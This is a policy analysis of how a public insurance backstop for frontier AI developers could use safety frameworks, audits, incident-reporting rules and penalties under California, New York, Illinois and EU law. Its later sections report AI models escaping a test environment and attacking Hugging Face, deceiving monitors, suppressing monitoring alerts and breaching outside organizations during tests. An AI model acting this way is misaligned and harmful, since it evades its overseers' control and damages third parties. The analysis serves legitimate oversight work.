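The companies also decide for themselves when a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company reached that conclusion after running its own tests and consulting experts. The announcement suggests that a developer will sometimes apply a threshold against its commercial interest, but an insurer can't tell from it whether another developer with similar results and less money would have done the same.

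### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, it was the first framework of this kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did, and to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

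Anthropic makes a serious argument that if one careful developer stopped development while others continued with weak safeguards, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic promises to follow those recommendations more closely when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. It also introduced a safety roadmap, whose goals are public but "not hard commitments," and regular risk reports, which explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It is reasonable for a company to weigh the two, but an insurer needs to estimate the likelihood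 and size of claims, and a model with enormous benefits for the world could still have a 1 percent chance of causing a $50 billion claim.

GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It adds that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond. Honesty is also better than a false promise for a backstop. But if the government had priced a policy in January on the assumption that Anthropic would pause, by March it would have been carrying more risk, or would at least have lost a protection it thought it had.

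SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made the change, and it does not forbid a developer from weakening its framework. The developer must comply with its current version. Because Anthropic keeps its SB 53 framework separate from its general policy, the change might not have counted as a change to the legally required document. That would depend on whether the SB 53 framework had repeated or referred to the pledge to pause.

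OpenAI similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Two leading developers have therefore made some of their commitments depend on what their competitors do, so an insurer can't assess those commitments by looking at one company.

A backstop could reduce this problem by requiring the same safeguards from every developer that wanted coverage. Anthropic says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. But if the scheme were voluntary, a reckless competitor could stay outside it, and Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge would still apply.

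### Rules on publishing and justifying changes

Under both state laws, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer can therefore weaken a safeguard almost a month before telling the public, and no official has to accept the justification. Neither law defines "material," so a developer might also treat a gradual loosening as a series of minor edits.

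A developer can remove information from the published version where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An insurer would want the full text, because a developer may have good reason to hide the strength of a safeguard from attackers.

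The EU code gives the regulator more information than the California and New York laws do, but gives the public less. Signatories must give every update a version number, a date and a record of what changed and why, and must send the AI Office the unredacted document within five business days of approving it internally. They have to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They must also keep their frameworks at least state of the art, so the AI Office could object to a weaker version on its merits. It isn't clear that any state official can do the same.

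Frequent revision doesn't necessarily mean that a framework is getting weaker. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. According to its change log, version 3.2, issued on 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in the company's governance, the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. Axios reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after the Hugging Face breach and the findings about Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that these events made stronger monitoring and containment more urgent. An insurer should want a developer to revise its framework after such events. It should also want to read the new version before the developer drops the old safeguards, which a 30-day rule doesn't guarantee.

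### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria for grading these documents from A to F. Some criteria concern whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Others concern whether the company is likely to follow it and whether outsiders can tell. Anderljung later helped lead the drafting of the EU safety chapter, which also separates a framework's adequacy from the company's adherence to it.

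In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52 percent. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or had a systematic way of looking for unknown risks.

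The 52 percent figure is the most useful one for a backstop. It suggests that most companies could improve considerably by copying what a competitor already does, so a scheme could require much more without waiting for new research. It also suggests that the best current practice would fall well short of what those other industries expect.

The scoring criteria favor numerical estimates of risk, which may be hard to produce honestly for events that have never happened. The scores also depend on a framework's text, so a company would score well with a fine document that nobody follows, or badly despite excellent unwritten practices. The study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic replaced its policy and OpenAI began to rewrite its own. An insurer therefore shouldn't treat a difference of a few points between two companies as a difference in danger. The finding that even the best framework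 scored only 35 percent is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on how the companies rank.

### Whether insurance money would reward vague promises

Developers who write their own safety frameworks have a reason to keep them vague, because a precise promise is easier to break and easier for others to prove broken. If a developer promises to test every model for 200 hours and stops at 190, it has broken its promise. Had it promised only "appropriate testing," the same 190 hours would probably comply. The state laws already create this incentive, but either state can seek at most $1 million for a first violation. With a backstop, developers could have far more to lose.

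Suppose a developer faces a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster for which the backstop would pay $10 billion. The cover is then worth about $100 million a year on average to the developer. Suppose also that, after a disaster, the government would have a 20 percent chance of finding a broken promise and refusing to pay if the developer's framework were precise, but only a 2 percent chance if it were vague. The precise framework would reduce the expected value of the cover by $20 million a year, and the vague one by $2 million. The developer could therefore save $18 million a year by having its lawyers reword a few paragraphs to make the framework vaguer, without making any model safer.

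Some current wording already gives developers leeway. Anthropic says it expects to meet its recommended standard for the simpler weapons threshold continuously, but can't guarantee it against attackers who keep adapting. That is probably an honest description of the problem, but a commitment worded this way would be very hard to breach. Anthropic can be more exact, as in its threshold for automated research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI research probably causes progress to double in speed. Anthropic says it loosened other commitments because of competition between developers, so the wording isn't good evidence that legal risk has already made frameworks vaguer. The worry is that they could become vaguer once billions of dollars depended on the wording.

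Defenders of developer-written frameworks can argue that publication exposes vague ones. Customers, journalists and insurers can compare frameworks, as the scoring studies show outsiders do, and a company whose framework is vaguer than a competitor's may be embarrassed into improving it. But embarrassment works slowly, and the companies with the lowest scores have so far accepted them. The argument would be much stronger if the scheme's officials could charge a developer more for a vague framework or refuse to accept it. They would then be judging whether frameworks are adequate, which the state laws don't require anyone to do.

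Developers' knowledge of their own systems is a good reason to let them propose the safety measures. They can see how a model was trained, which safeguards failed in testing and what the next model will be able to do. A legislature that wrote the safeguards itself would probably choose some useless ones. But that knowledge doesn't make a company the right judge of how much of the risk the public should insure. Anthropic admits that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's," so it wants someone outside the companies to decide which arguments are adequate.

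The strongest argument for letting developers write their own frameworks is that fixed technical rules go out of date quickly. If a statute had required a particular filter in 2023, developers might still be maintaining it for models that attackers can manipulate in quite different ways. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be needed. OpenAI began rewriting its framework only 16 months after the last major update. These are reasons not to fix the method, but a scheme could still fix the required result, such as how often a safeguard may fail when experts attack it, and let each developer decide how to achieve it.

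## What evidence shows that a developer complies

An insurer that limits how often a safeguard may fail needs a way to measure its actual failure rate. Ordinary insurers already struggle with this because, CSIS reports, they can't see whether their customers' claimed controls exist. CSIS says the cyber insurance market matured without a way to verify those controls, so insurers could charge more for poor security but had little means of correcting it.

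A public backstop for frontier developers would start with more written evidence than the cyber insurers had, because all three regimes make developers document their safety work. But the most useful documents are confidential, and neither California nor New York requires anyone outside the company to verify its account.

### The documents and who can read them

The table lists the main documents other than incident reports. The last column applies if an American federal agency runs the backstop and asks the regulator for a copy.

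| Document | Who can read it | Could the agency get the full text from the regulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and transparency report, California and New York | Anyone, with redactions | Not routinely, because the developer keeps the full text |
| Summary of risks from internal use, California | Office of Emergency Services | Doubtful |
| Summary of risks from internal use, New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, if the office agrees |
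| Disclosure statement, New York | The same office; the public sees a list of filers | Probably, but it covers only identity, ownership and contacts |
| Safety framework and model reports, EU code | European AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Only under a confidentiality arrangement |

In both states, a large developer's transparency report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. An insurer can read the developer's conclusions in a summary but may find few of the test results behind them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best disclosures but does not require them to.

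Neither law has a clause that gives an official the unredacted text of these documents on request, though an attorney general could probably obtain it during a lawsuit. The backstop could ask the applicant for the unredacted text and refuse cover if the applicant declined. It should also ask the applicant to keep the text for longer than the five years the laws require, because a model released in 2027 could still cause a disaster in 2033.

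An insurer could learn about models that no customer has seen from the summaries of internal-use risk. But California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public-records law doesn't apply to them. SB 53 lets the office or the attorney general send incident reports and employees' complaints to the federal government, but the clause doesn't mention the summaries or list foreign governments as recipients. Officials might find another legal basis for sharing the summaries, but a scheme couldn't rely on that.

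New York allows more sharing. Its office may pass the summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and the summaries remain exempt from the state's public-records law after the transfer. A federal agency would qualify, but a private insurer covering the layer of losses below the government's would not.

An EU model report contains far more than any of these documents, but the public sees at most a summary. The AI Act allows the European Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. An American insurance program might not count as a regulator, and even if it did, it would need such an arrangement.

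The developer is the easiest source for all the confidential documents, since neither state law stops it from sending an insurer a copy of its own filing. But it could send a more flattering version than the regulator received. To prevent this, the scheme could require each applicant to authorize the regulators to confirm that the two versions match.

### What officials in California and New York check

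SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but it doesn't require anyone to review their frameworks, transparency reports or internal-use summaries. The attorney general can sue over a defective document only if someone notices the defect, and an error in a confidential summary could go unnoticed for years.

New York's office has a wider job than California's, including monitoring compliance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm adds that the office's parent department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. But the amended Act requires the office to review only incident reports, so how much else it checks will depend on its staff and ambition.

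Neither California nor New York requires outsiders to test the models, though they may have done so. A developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but one that hired none could comply by saying so. An insurer could at least treat that answer as a warning.

### Whether New York requires an audit

Published accounts differ on whether the RAISE Act requires audits. CSIS's September 2026 paper lists New York among the states that require them. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a law firm's note on the version signed in December 2025, also lists audits among large developers' duties. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit.

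Davis Wright Tremaine is right that the amended RAISE Act does not require developers to hire an auditor. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repeals and replaces the whole article of the general business law that contained the original Act, so an audit clause could not have survived by oversight. None of the new article's ten sections contains such a requirement. The article mentions outside assessors only twice. A developer must describe in its framework its approach to using them, and it must disclose their involvement in its transparency reports.

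Sources also disagree about when New York dropped the audit requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places it in the bill as introduced, while Cooley's comparison shows it remaining until the March 2026 amendment. The date doesn't matter to an insurer, because the law that takes effect in January 2027 doesn't include the requirement.

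The new office probably couldn't restore the audit requirement by rule. It could reasonably use its power over reporting to demand copies of audits that developers had already commissioned. But ordering developers to hire auditors would add a duty that the legislature had left out, and a court might well reject the order.

According to MultiState, the expert group that advised California on frontier AI recommended third-party audits and called independent risk assessment "essential." The legislature praised the group's principles in SB 53's findings, but the law requires no audit.

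### Outside evaluation under the EU code

The EU code is the only one of the three regimes that requires outside testing. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, a mirror of the Wikipedia article, describes two exceptions. A signatory can skip the outside tests if it shows, partly by comparing benchmark scores, that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it is unable to appoint a qualified evaluator.

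The first exception makes sense for small updates, because repeating a month of biological testing after each one would waste scarce experts' time. But the insurer would then be relying on tests of a different model from the one it covers. If the benchmarks didn't measure a new ability, the two models could look equally safe when they weren't.

The second exception worries an insurer more. Few organizations can test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so a developer may be most likely to lack an evaluator for the risks that could cause the largest claims. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) partly addresses this by requiring the signatory to search early for an evaluator and to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The signatory must also include any available reports from outside evaluators in its model report,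 or explain why it used no outside evaluator. A backstop that obtained the model report could therefore tell whether the developer had used an exception, and could pay for an evaluator itself if the developer had failed to find one.

Even a full outside evaluation tests the model without auditing the company. An evaluator might spend two weeks trying to get a model to plan a cyberattack, while an auditor would check whether the developer had run the tests it promised, whether managers had overruled the results, and whether the safeguards in the report were the ones currently protecting customers. The code leaves these audit checks to the signatory's own yearly assessment and to the AI Office.

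The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for these providers since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and require a provider to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. When it evaluates a model, it can ask for access to the source code. Because the AI Office asked about independent evaluation in its August requests, the Commission may soon learn which companies relied on the exceptions.

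These powers could produce better evidence than anything in the state laws, but the Commission decides when to use them and doesn't inspect every provider on a schedule. If an applicant reported that it had never received a request, the insurer wouldn't know whether the AI Office was satisfied or hadn't looked yet. The insurer would learn more from a record of requests and the provider's answers.

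### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as such, whichever is later. The act uses the same definitions of catastrophic risk and large frontier developer as California and New York. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

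The auditor checks compliance with only one section of the Act, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, false statements and redactions. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the Act's obligations generally. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so an auditor could give a clean report to a company that had hidden an incident. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of them have real authority.

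The company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material departures, describe the methods used and the information reviewed, and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

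This would be much better evidence than a framework on a website, because someone outside the company would have compared the framework with what the company did. The insurer could read a redacted copy, which the company must publish within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials receive the same redacted copy, so a scheme that wanted the full report would again have to ask the applicant. The company must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, which suits insurance better than California's five-year limit for redacted documents.

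The audit mostly measures whether the developer kept its own promises, since the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether those promises were sufficient. The ban on false statements could widen the audit somewhat. If the developer had claimed that its model couldn't help build a weapon, the auditor would need evidence that the claim was true, or at least reasonable and honest. A developer could avoid that inquiry by making weaker claims or none.

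The bill's drafters found it hard to decide who could be an auditor. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that Senate Republican leader John Curran objected in May that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from doing the job. Amendments then required auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

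These rules limit who can serve as auditor, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor. The text doesn't expressly ban the auditor from selling consulting services to the same company, and it doesn't require the auditor to have a state license. An auditor that wants to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient. The scheme could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor from a panel and billing the company.

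Ninia Linero, representing the industry group TechNet, raised a different objection, that Illinois would be requiring private parties to make "highly subjective determinations." Some of the audit is factual, such as whether a company published a report before releasing a model. But deciding whether a company "substantially" complied with a vague framework takes judgment. The Act's reference to generally accepted auditing standards won't help much, because those standards were written for financial accounts and frontier AI safety has no settled equivalent. The objection is a reason to write better standards, as CSIS recommends, and it applies at least as strongly when a company judges its own compliance.

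The Illinois audits may come too late for a scheme that could start in 2027. The state's duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started work that day would have no record of compliance under the Illinois Act to examine. The first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029, and Congress could preempt the audit requirement before then.

Illinois will let a developer comply with an equivalent federal law instead of the state Act, but only if that law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. If Congress required such audits in the backstop statute, one audit might satisfy both governments. Illinois would have to decide whether a voluntary insurance program counts as requiring audits, since developers could choose not to join.

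### A signed statement in place of a certificate

No official certifies that a developer complies with any of the three regimes. The AI Act reserves its "presumption of conformity" for providers that follow harmonised standards, although CSET writes that following the EU code gives a provider that presumption, which an American insurer could mistake for a certificate.

The scheme therefore has to reach its own judgment or accept the developer's. Its own judgment would require staff who could read a model report and recognize a badly designed test. They would be expensive, and the companies they examined would try to hire them. Relying instead on a statement signed by the developer's chief executive would cost almost nothing.

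New York's Department of Financial Services already requires the banks, insurers and other companies it regulates to certify each year that they materially complied with its cybersecurity rules or acknowledge that they did not. The top executive and the head of information security must both sign the statement. The department's new AI office might use its reporting powers to ask frontier developers for a similar statement, and a backstop could then ask for the same document.

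Having to sign a compliance statement gives an executive a reason to ask questions first. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime, so an executive who did so in a statement to a federal backstop could be prosecuted. But the statement can only reflect what the signer knows, and the chief executive of a careless company may sign honestly because nobody has looked for the problems.

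A lawyer could approve the statement in an afternoon if it said only that the company "complies with SB 53." The scheme could make approval harder by asking for specific facts, such as the date each safeguard was last tested, its failure rate, the outside evaluators who took part, and every departure from the company's framework. Signatories to the EU code already have to record such departures in their yearly assessments. An auditor could later check each answer.

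### Bans on false statements

The California and New York bans on materially false statements also cover unpublished statements. A developer that lied about catastrophic risk on an insurance application would probably break both laws, even if only the insurer saw the answer.

The bans on false statements should deter developers from claiming safeguards they don't have. They do much less when a developer doesn't know about a danger, because a company that has never tested for it can truthfully report that it has found no evidence of it. The scheme would have to require companies to report what they tested for as well as what they found.

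Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under either state's law. The RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that SB 53 does not expressly bar such suits, but a private insurer that a developer had misled would still do better to rely on the terms of its own policy. In Europe, the Commission can fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Fines for incomplete answers address one weakness of the state laws, since a developer can leave out a bad result without making a false statement.

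### Employees who report problems

Employees can reveal what a developer's documents leave out, and California protects some of those who do. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not silence or punish a covered employee who reports, with reasonable cause, a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Unlike a private insurer, an agency running a federal backstop would probably count as a federal authority, so employees could report a misleading insurance application to it directly.

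If an employee shows in court that their report contributed to their punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. Employees who win can recover their lawyers' fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it a monthly update, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

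SB 53 already contains that internal channel, including its monthly and quarterly duties, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents it as something Illinois added to California's approach. An employee in New York would have to rely on general employment law.

California's definition of a covered employee includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who heard a colleague mislead an insurer would have to rely on the state's ordinary whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. Staff may also stay silent because they like their employer, own its shares or think the problem is minor. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a developer is careful.

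A backstop agency would need a way to learn about employees' complaints. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly figures on these complaints, but they will be anonymized and combined so that they don't identify any company. The attorney general may send individual complaints to the federal government, and the agency could ask for those about its applicants. It could also open its own hotline and use the anonymous complaints it receives to choose whom to audit first.

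### Ten applicants

An invented example shows how much an audit could improve on a document check. Suppose ten developers apply for cover and two of them are careless. A check that the required documents exist and look complete passes all the careful developers, but also 95 percent of the careless ones, because good paperwork is easy to produce. An audit used instead passes 90 percent of the careful developers and 40 percent of the careless ones. The figures below are averages over many groups of ten, so they include fractions of a company.

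| Entry test | Careful developers admitted | Careless developers admitted | Careless share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| Document check | 8 | 1.9 | 19% |
| Audit | 7.2 | 0.8 | 10% |

The document check is barely better than no test. The audit halves the share of careless developers but also excludes nearly one careful developer in each group.

The pass rates are guesses, since nobody has measured how well audits detect dangerous AI developers. An Illinois-style audit could pass far more than 40 percent of careless developers if they wrote weak frameworks and followed them. The example also assumes that the prospect of an audit doesn't change how careful a developer is. A developer that expected an audit might repair its safeguards first, which would make audits more valuable than the table suggests. It might also improve only what auditors check.

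Averages are also misleading with so few companies. If the auditor's errors are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the two careless developers passes, compared with over 99 percent for the document check. A car insurer with a million customers can absorb the losses from a known share of bad drivers, but a backstop might cover fewer than a dozen developers, and one careless developer could cause a loss large enough to exhaust all the private coverage that pays before the government does.

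The table also covers only the decision to admit a developer. Under the three regimes, a developer that failed the scheme's audit could keep releasing models unless a regulator acted separately. The scheme would owe nothing for a disaster the developer caused, but the victims would still ask the government for help.

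## Incident reports, penalties and loss of cover

A developer can lose control of a model soon after passing an audit. The scheme would then have to learn about the accident quickly and decide what to do about the developer's cover. All three sets of rules require developers to report serious incidents and let officials seek penalties, so a scheme could try to copy both the reporting duty and the penalties. Two leading developers had accidents during their own tests in 2026, so the rules can be checked against real events.

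### What developers must report, and how fast

The two state laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident." The California Legislature listed four kinds in SB 53:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or suffers an injury
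- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior

Only the clause on deception can cover an event that hurt nobody. If thieves copied a model's weights and no one was injured, neither state law would require a report, even though the government might be insuring harm the thieves caused later. California's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition that includes thefts resulting in property damage, but that definition doesn't apply to the developer's duty to report.

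The EU code covers a wider range of incidents. A signatory must report a serious incident if it knows or has good reason to suspect that its model was involved, and serious cybersecurity breaches count even if no one is injured. The code sets a different deadline for each kind of harm.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
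| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same as California | No separate deadline |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
| Recipient of the main report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
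| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who seeks or imposes it | Attorney general, through a lawsuit | Attorney general, through a lawsuit | European Commission |

The event that triggers a reporting deadline matters as much as the number of days allowed. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, lists "discover" among the terms that SB 53 leaves undefined and advises companies to define them. A company could spend three weeks deciding whether a strange log entry was an incident and only then start counting its 15 days. The New York State Senate left less room for this delay in the RAISE Act, because the 72 hours also begin when the developer learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A backstop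 should copy New York's wording.

The 24-hour warning goes to the police or another public-safety agency, which may have no reason to tell an insurance office. A scheme that copied this duty would have to add its own office as a second recipient. It would also need more information than the states collect. A state report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. That is enough to open a file but not to estimate a claim. The EU code also requires signatories to describe the chain of events, the harm, their response and, eventually, the root cause.

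### What the penalties amount to

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 18 minutes. The Commission could fine the same developer up to $900 million for breaching the AI Act, but not merely for departing from the voluntary code. The Commission can also impose a fine itself and defend it afterward before the EU's Court of Justice, while a state attorney general must first persuade a judge.

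State penalties could add up across violations. A large developer that failed to report 80 qualifying incidents could face up to $80 million in penalties in California. But both states tie the amount to the severity of the violation, so a court would probably not impose the maximum each time.

Losing public cover, worth about $100 million a year in the earlier example, would cost a developer far more than the state fines. Withdrawal of cover would therefore be the main punishment for breaking rules that the states treat as deserving a modest fine, and developers would fight it hard because of the money at stake.

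### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in a supposedly isolated environment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the models escaped, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

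The models had evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is the kind of conduct described in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. But published accounts mention no deaths or injuries and nothing close to the definition's threshold of $1 billion in property damage, so the three clauses that depend on harm would not have required a report.

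The remaining clause covers deception. OpenAI could argue that a model escaping from a test environment is different from a model deceiving its developer. Bonta's complaint makes a broader allegation that would help the state. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes it as describing OpenAI models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior." The exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception of the developer, so it probably wouldn't protect OpenAI if the company was measuring the models' hacking ability. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. On the public facts, a report was arguably due in California, but a careful lawyer could have advised the company otherwise.

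OpenAI seems to think the law should cover such events more clearly. In August it asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The request suggests a gap in SB 53, though OpenAI benefits from that reading, because it can't have missed a reporting deadline if the law didn't require a report.

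The EU code, which OpenAI has signed, fits the event better because it treats cyberattacks involving a signatory's model as serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI might dispute whether the duty extended to the unreleased model, but it would have struggled to argue that the attack as a whole fell outside the code.

The deadlines would have differed by almost two weeks. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Counting from 20 July, a report would have been due in Europe by 25 July and in California by 4 August. New York's deadline would have been 23 July if the RAISE Act had been in force. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping. If he proves it, New York's deadline would have run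 from an earlier date under its "reasonable belief" test, but California's might not have, because SB 53 doesn't define "discover".

No incident report from OpenAI to California's Office of Emergency Services has become public. OpenAI may still have filed one, since the state's public-records law doesn't apply to these reports. The office must publish yearly figures from January 2027, but they will be anonymized and combined. An insurer relying on public sources therefore couldn't tell whether OpenAI had met its reporting duty in the best-known AI accident of the year.

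### Anthropic's test breaches

Later in July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organizations during tests. The tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The harm again appears to have been far below the thresholds in the state laws. The clause on deception fits even less well here, because if a faulty setup had left the models connected to real systems, they would not have needed to deceive Anthropic. The EU code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches probably applied, since Anthropic has signed the code too. No official has said whether the company reported to the AI Office or to California.

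The gap between April and July exposes a weakness in all three regimes. Every reporting deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't monitor its tests may never have anything to report. OpenAI's proposal for compulsory monitoring would address this, and a backstop could adopt it without waiting for California. The backstop could also require a report whenever a model enters a third party's system without permission, regardless of the damage. Insurers could learn a lot from near misses because they have so few losses to study.

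A later disclosure by OpenAI comes closer to meeting the state definition. According to the Associated Press, the company reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exception for evaluations would be less likely to apply, because the agents were doing actual work rather than being tested. It would still be debatable whether they showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

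### Enforcement to December 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework as a precaution. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that this level required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself and that OpenAI had released the model without them. According to Fortune, OpenAI considered the framework's wording ambiguous, read it as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

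The dispute is over the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI wrote and was the first to interpret. The Midas Project's reading may well be the natural one, but a court would have to decide whether OpenAI's reading was reasonable. California's attorney general appears to have taken no public action on the allegation.

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in, though apparently under older laws. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a claim that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. IBTimes UK describes two counts, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. News accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices,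 so the state could use a breach of SB 53 to support that count.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to OpenAI's technical reports and stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, while Bonta is using the older laws to seek court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. Those penalties can add up to large sums because California courts can count many violations. In a suit against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties under the state's consumer laws, based on the number of misleading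 communications.

SB 53 leaves developers' duties under other laws in place, so California can still sue a developer over unsafe testing even if the developer complies with SB 53. A backstop that required only compliance with SB 53 could miss the most serious case that California has brought against a frontier developer.

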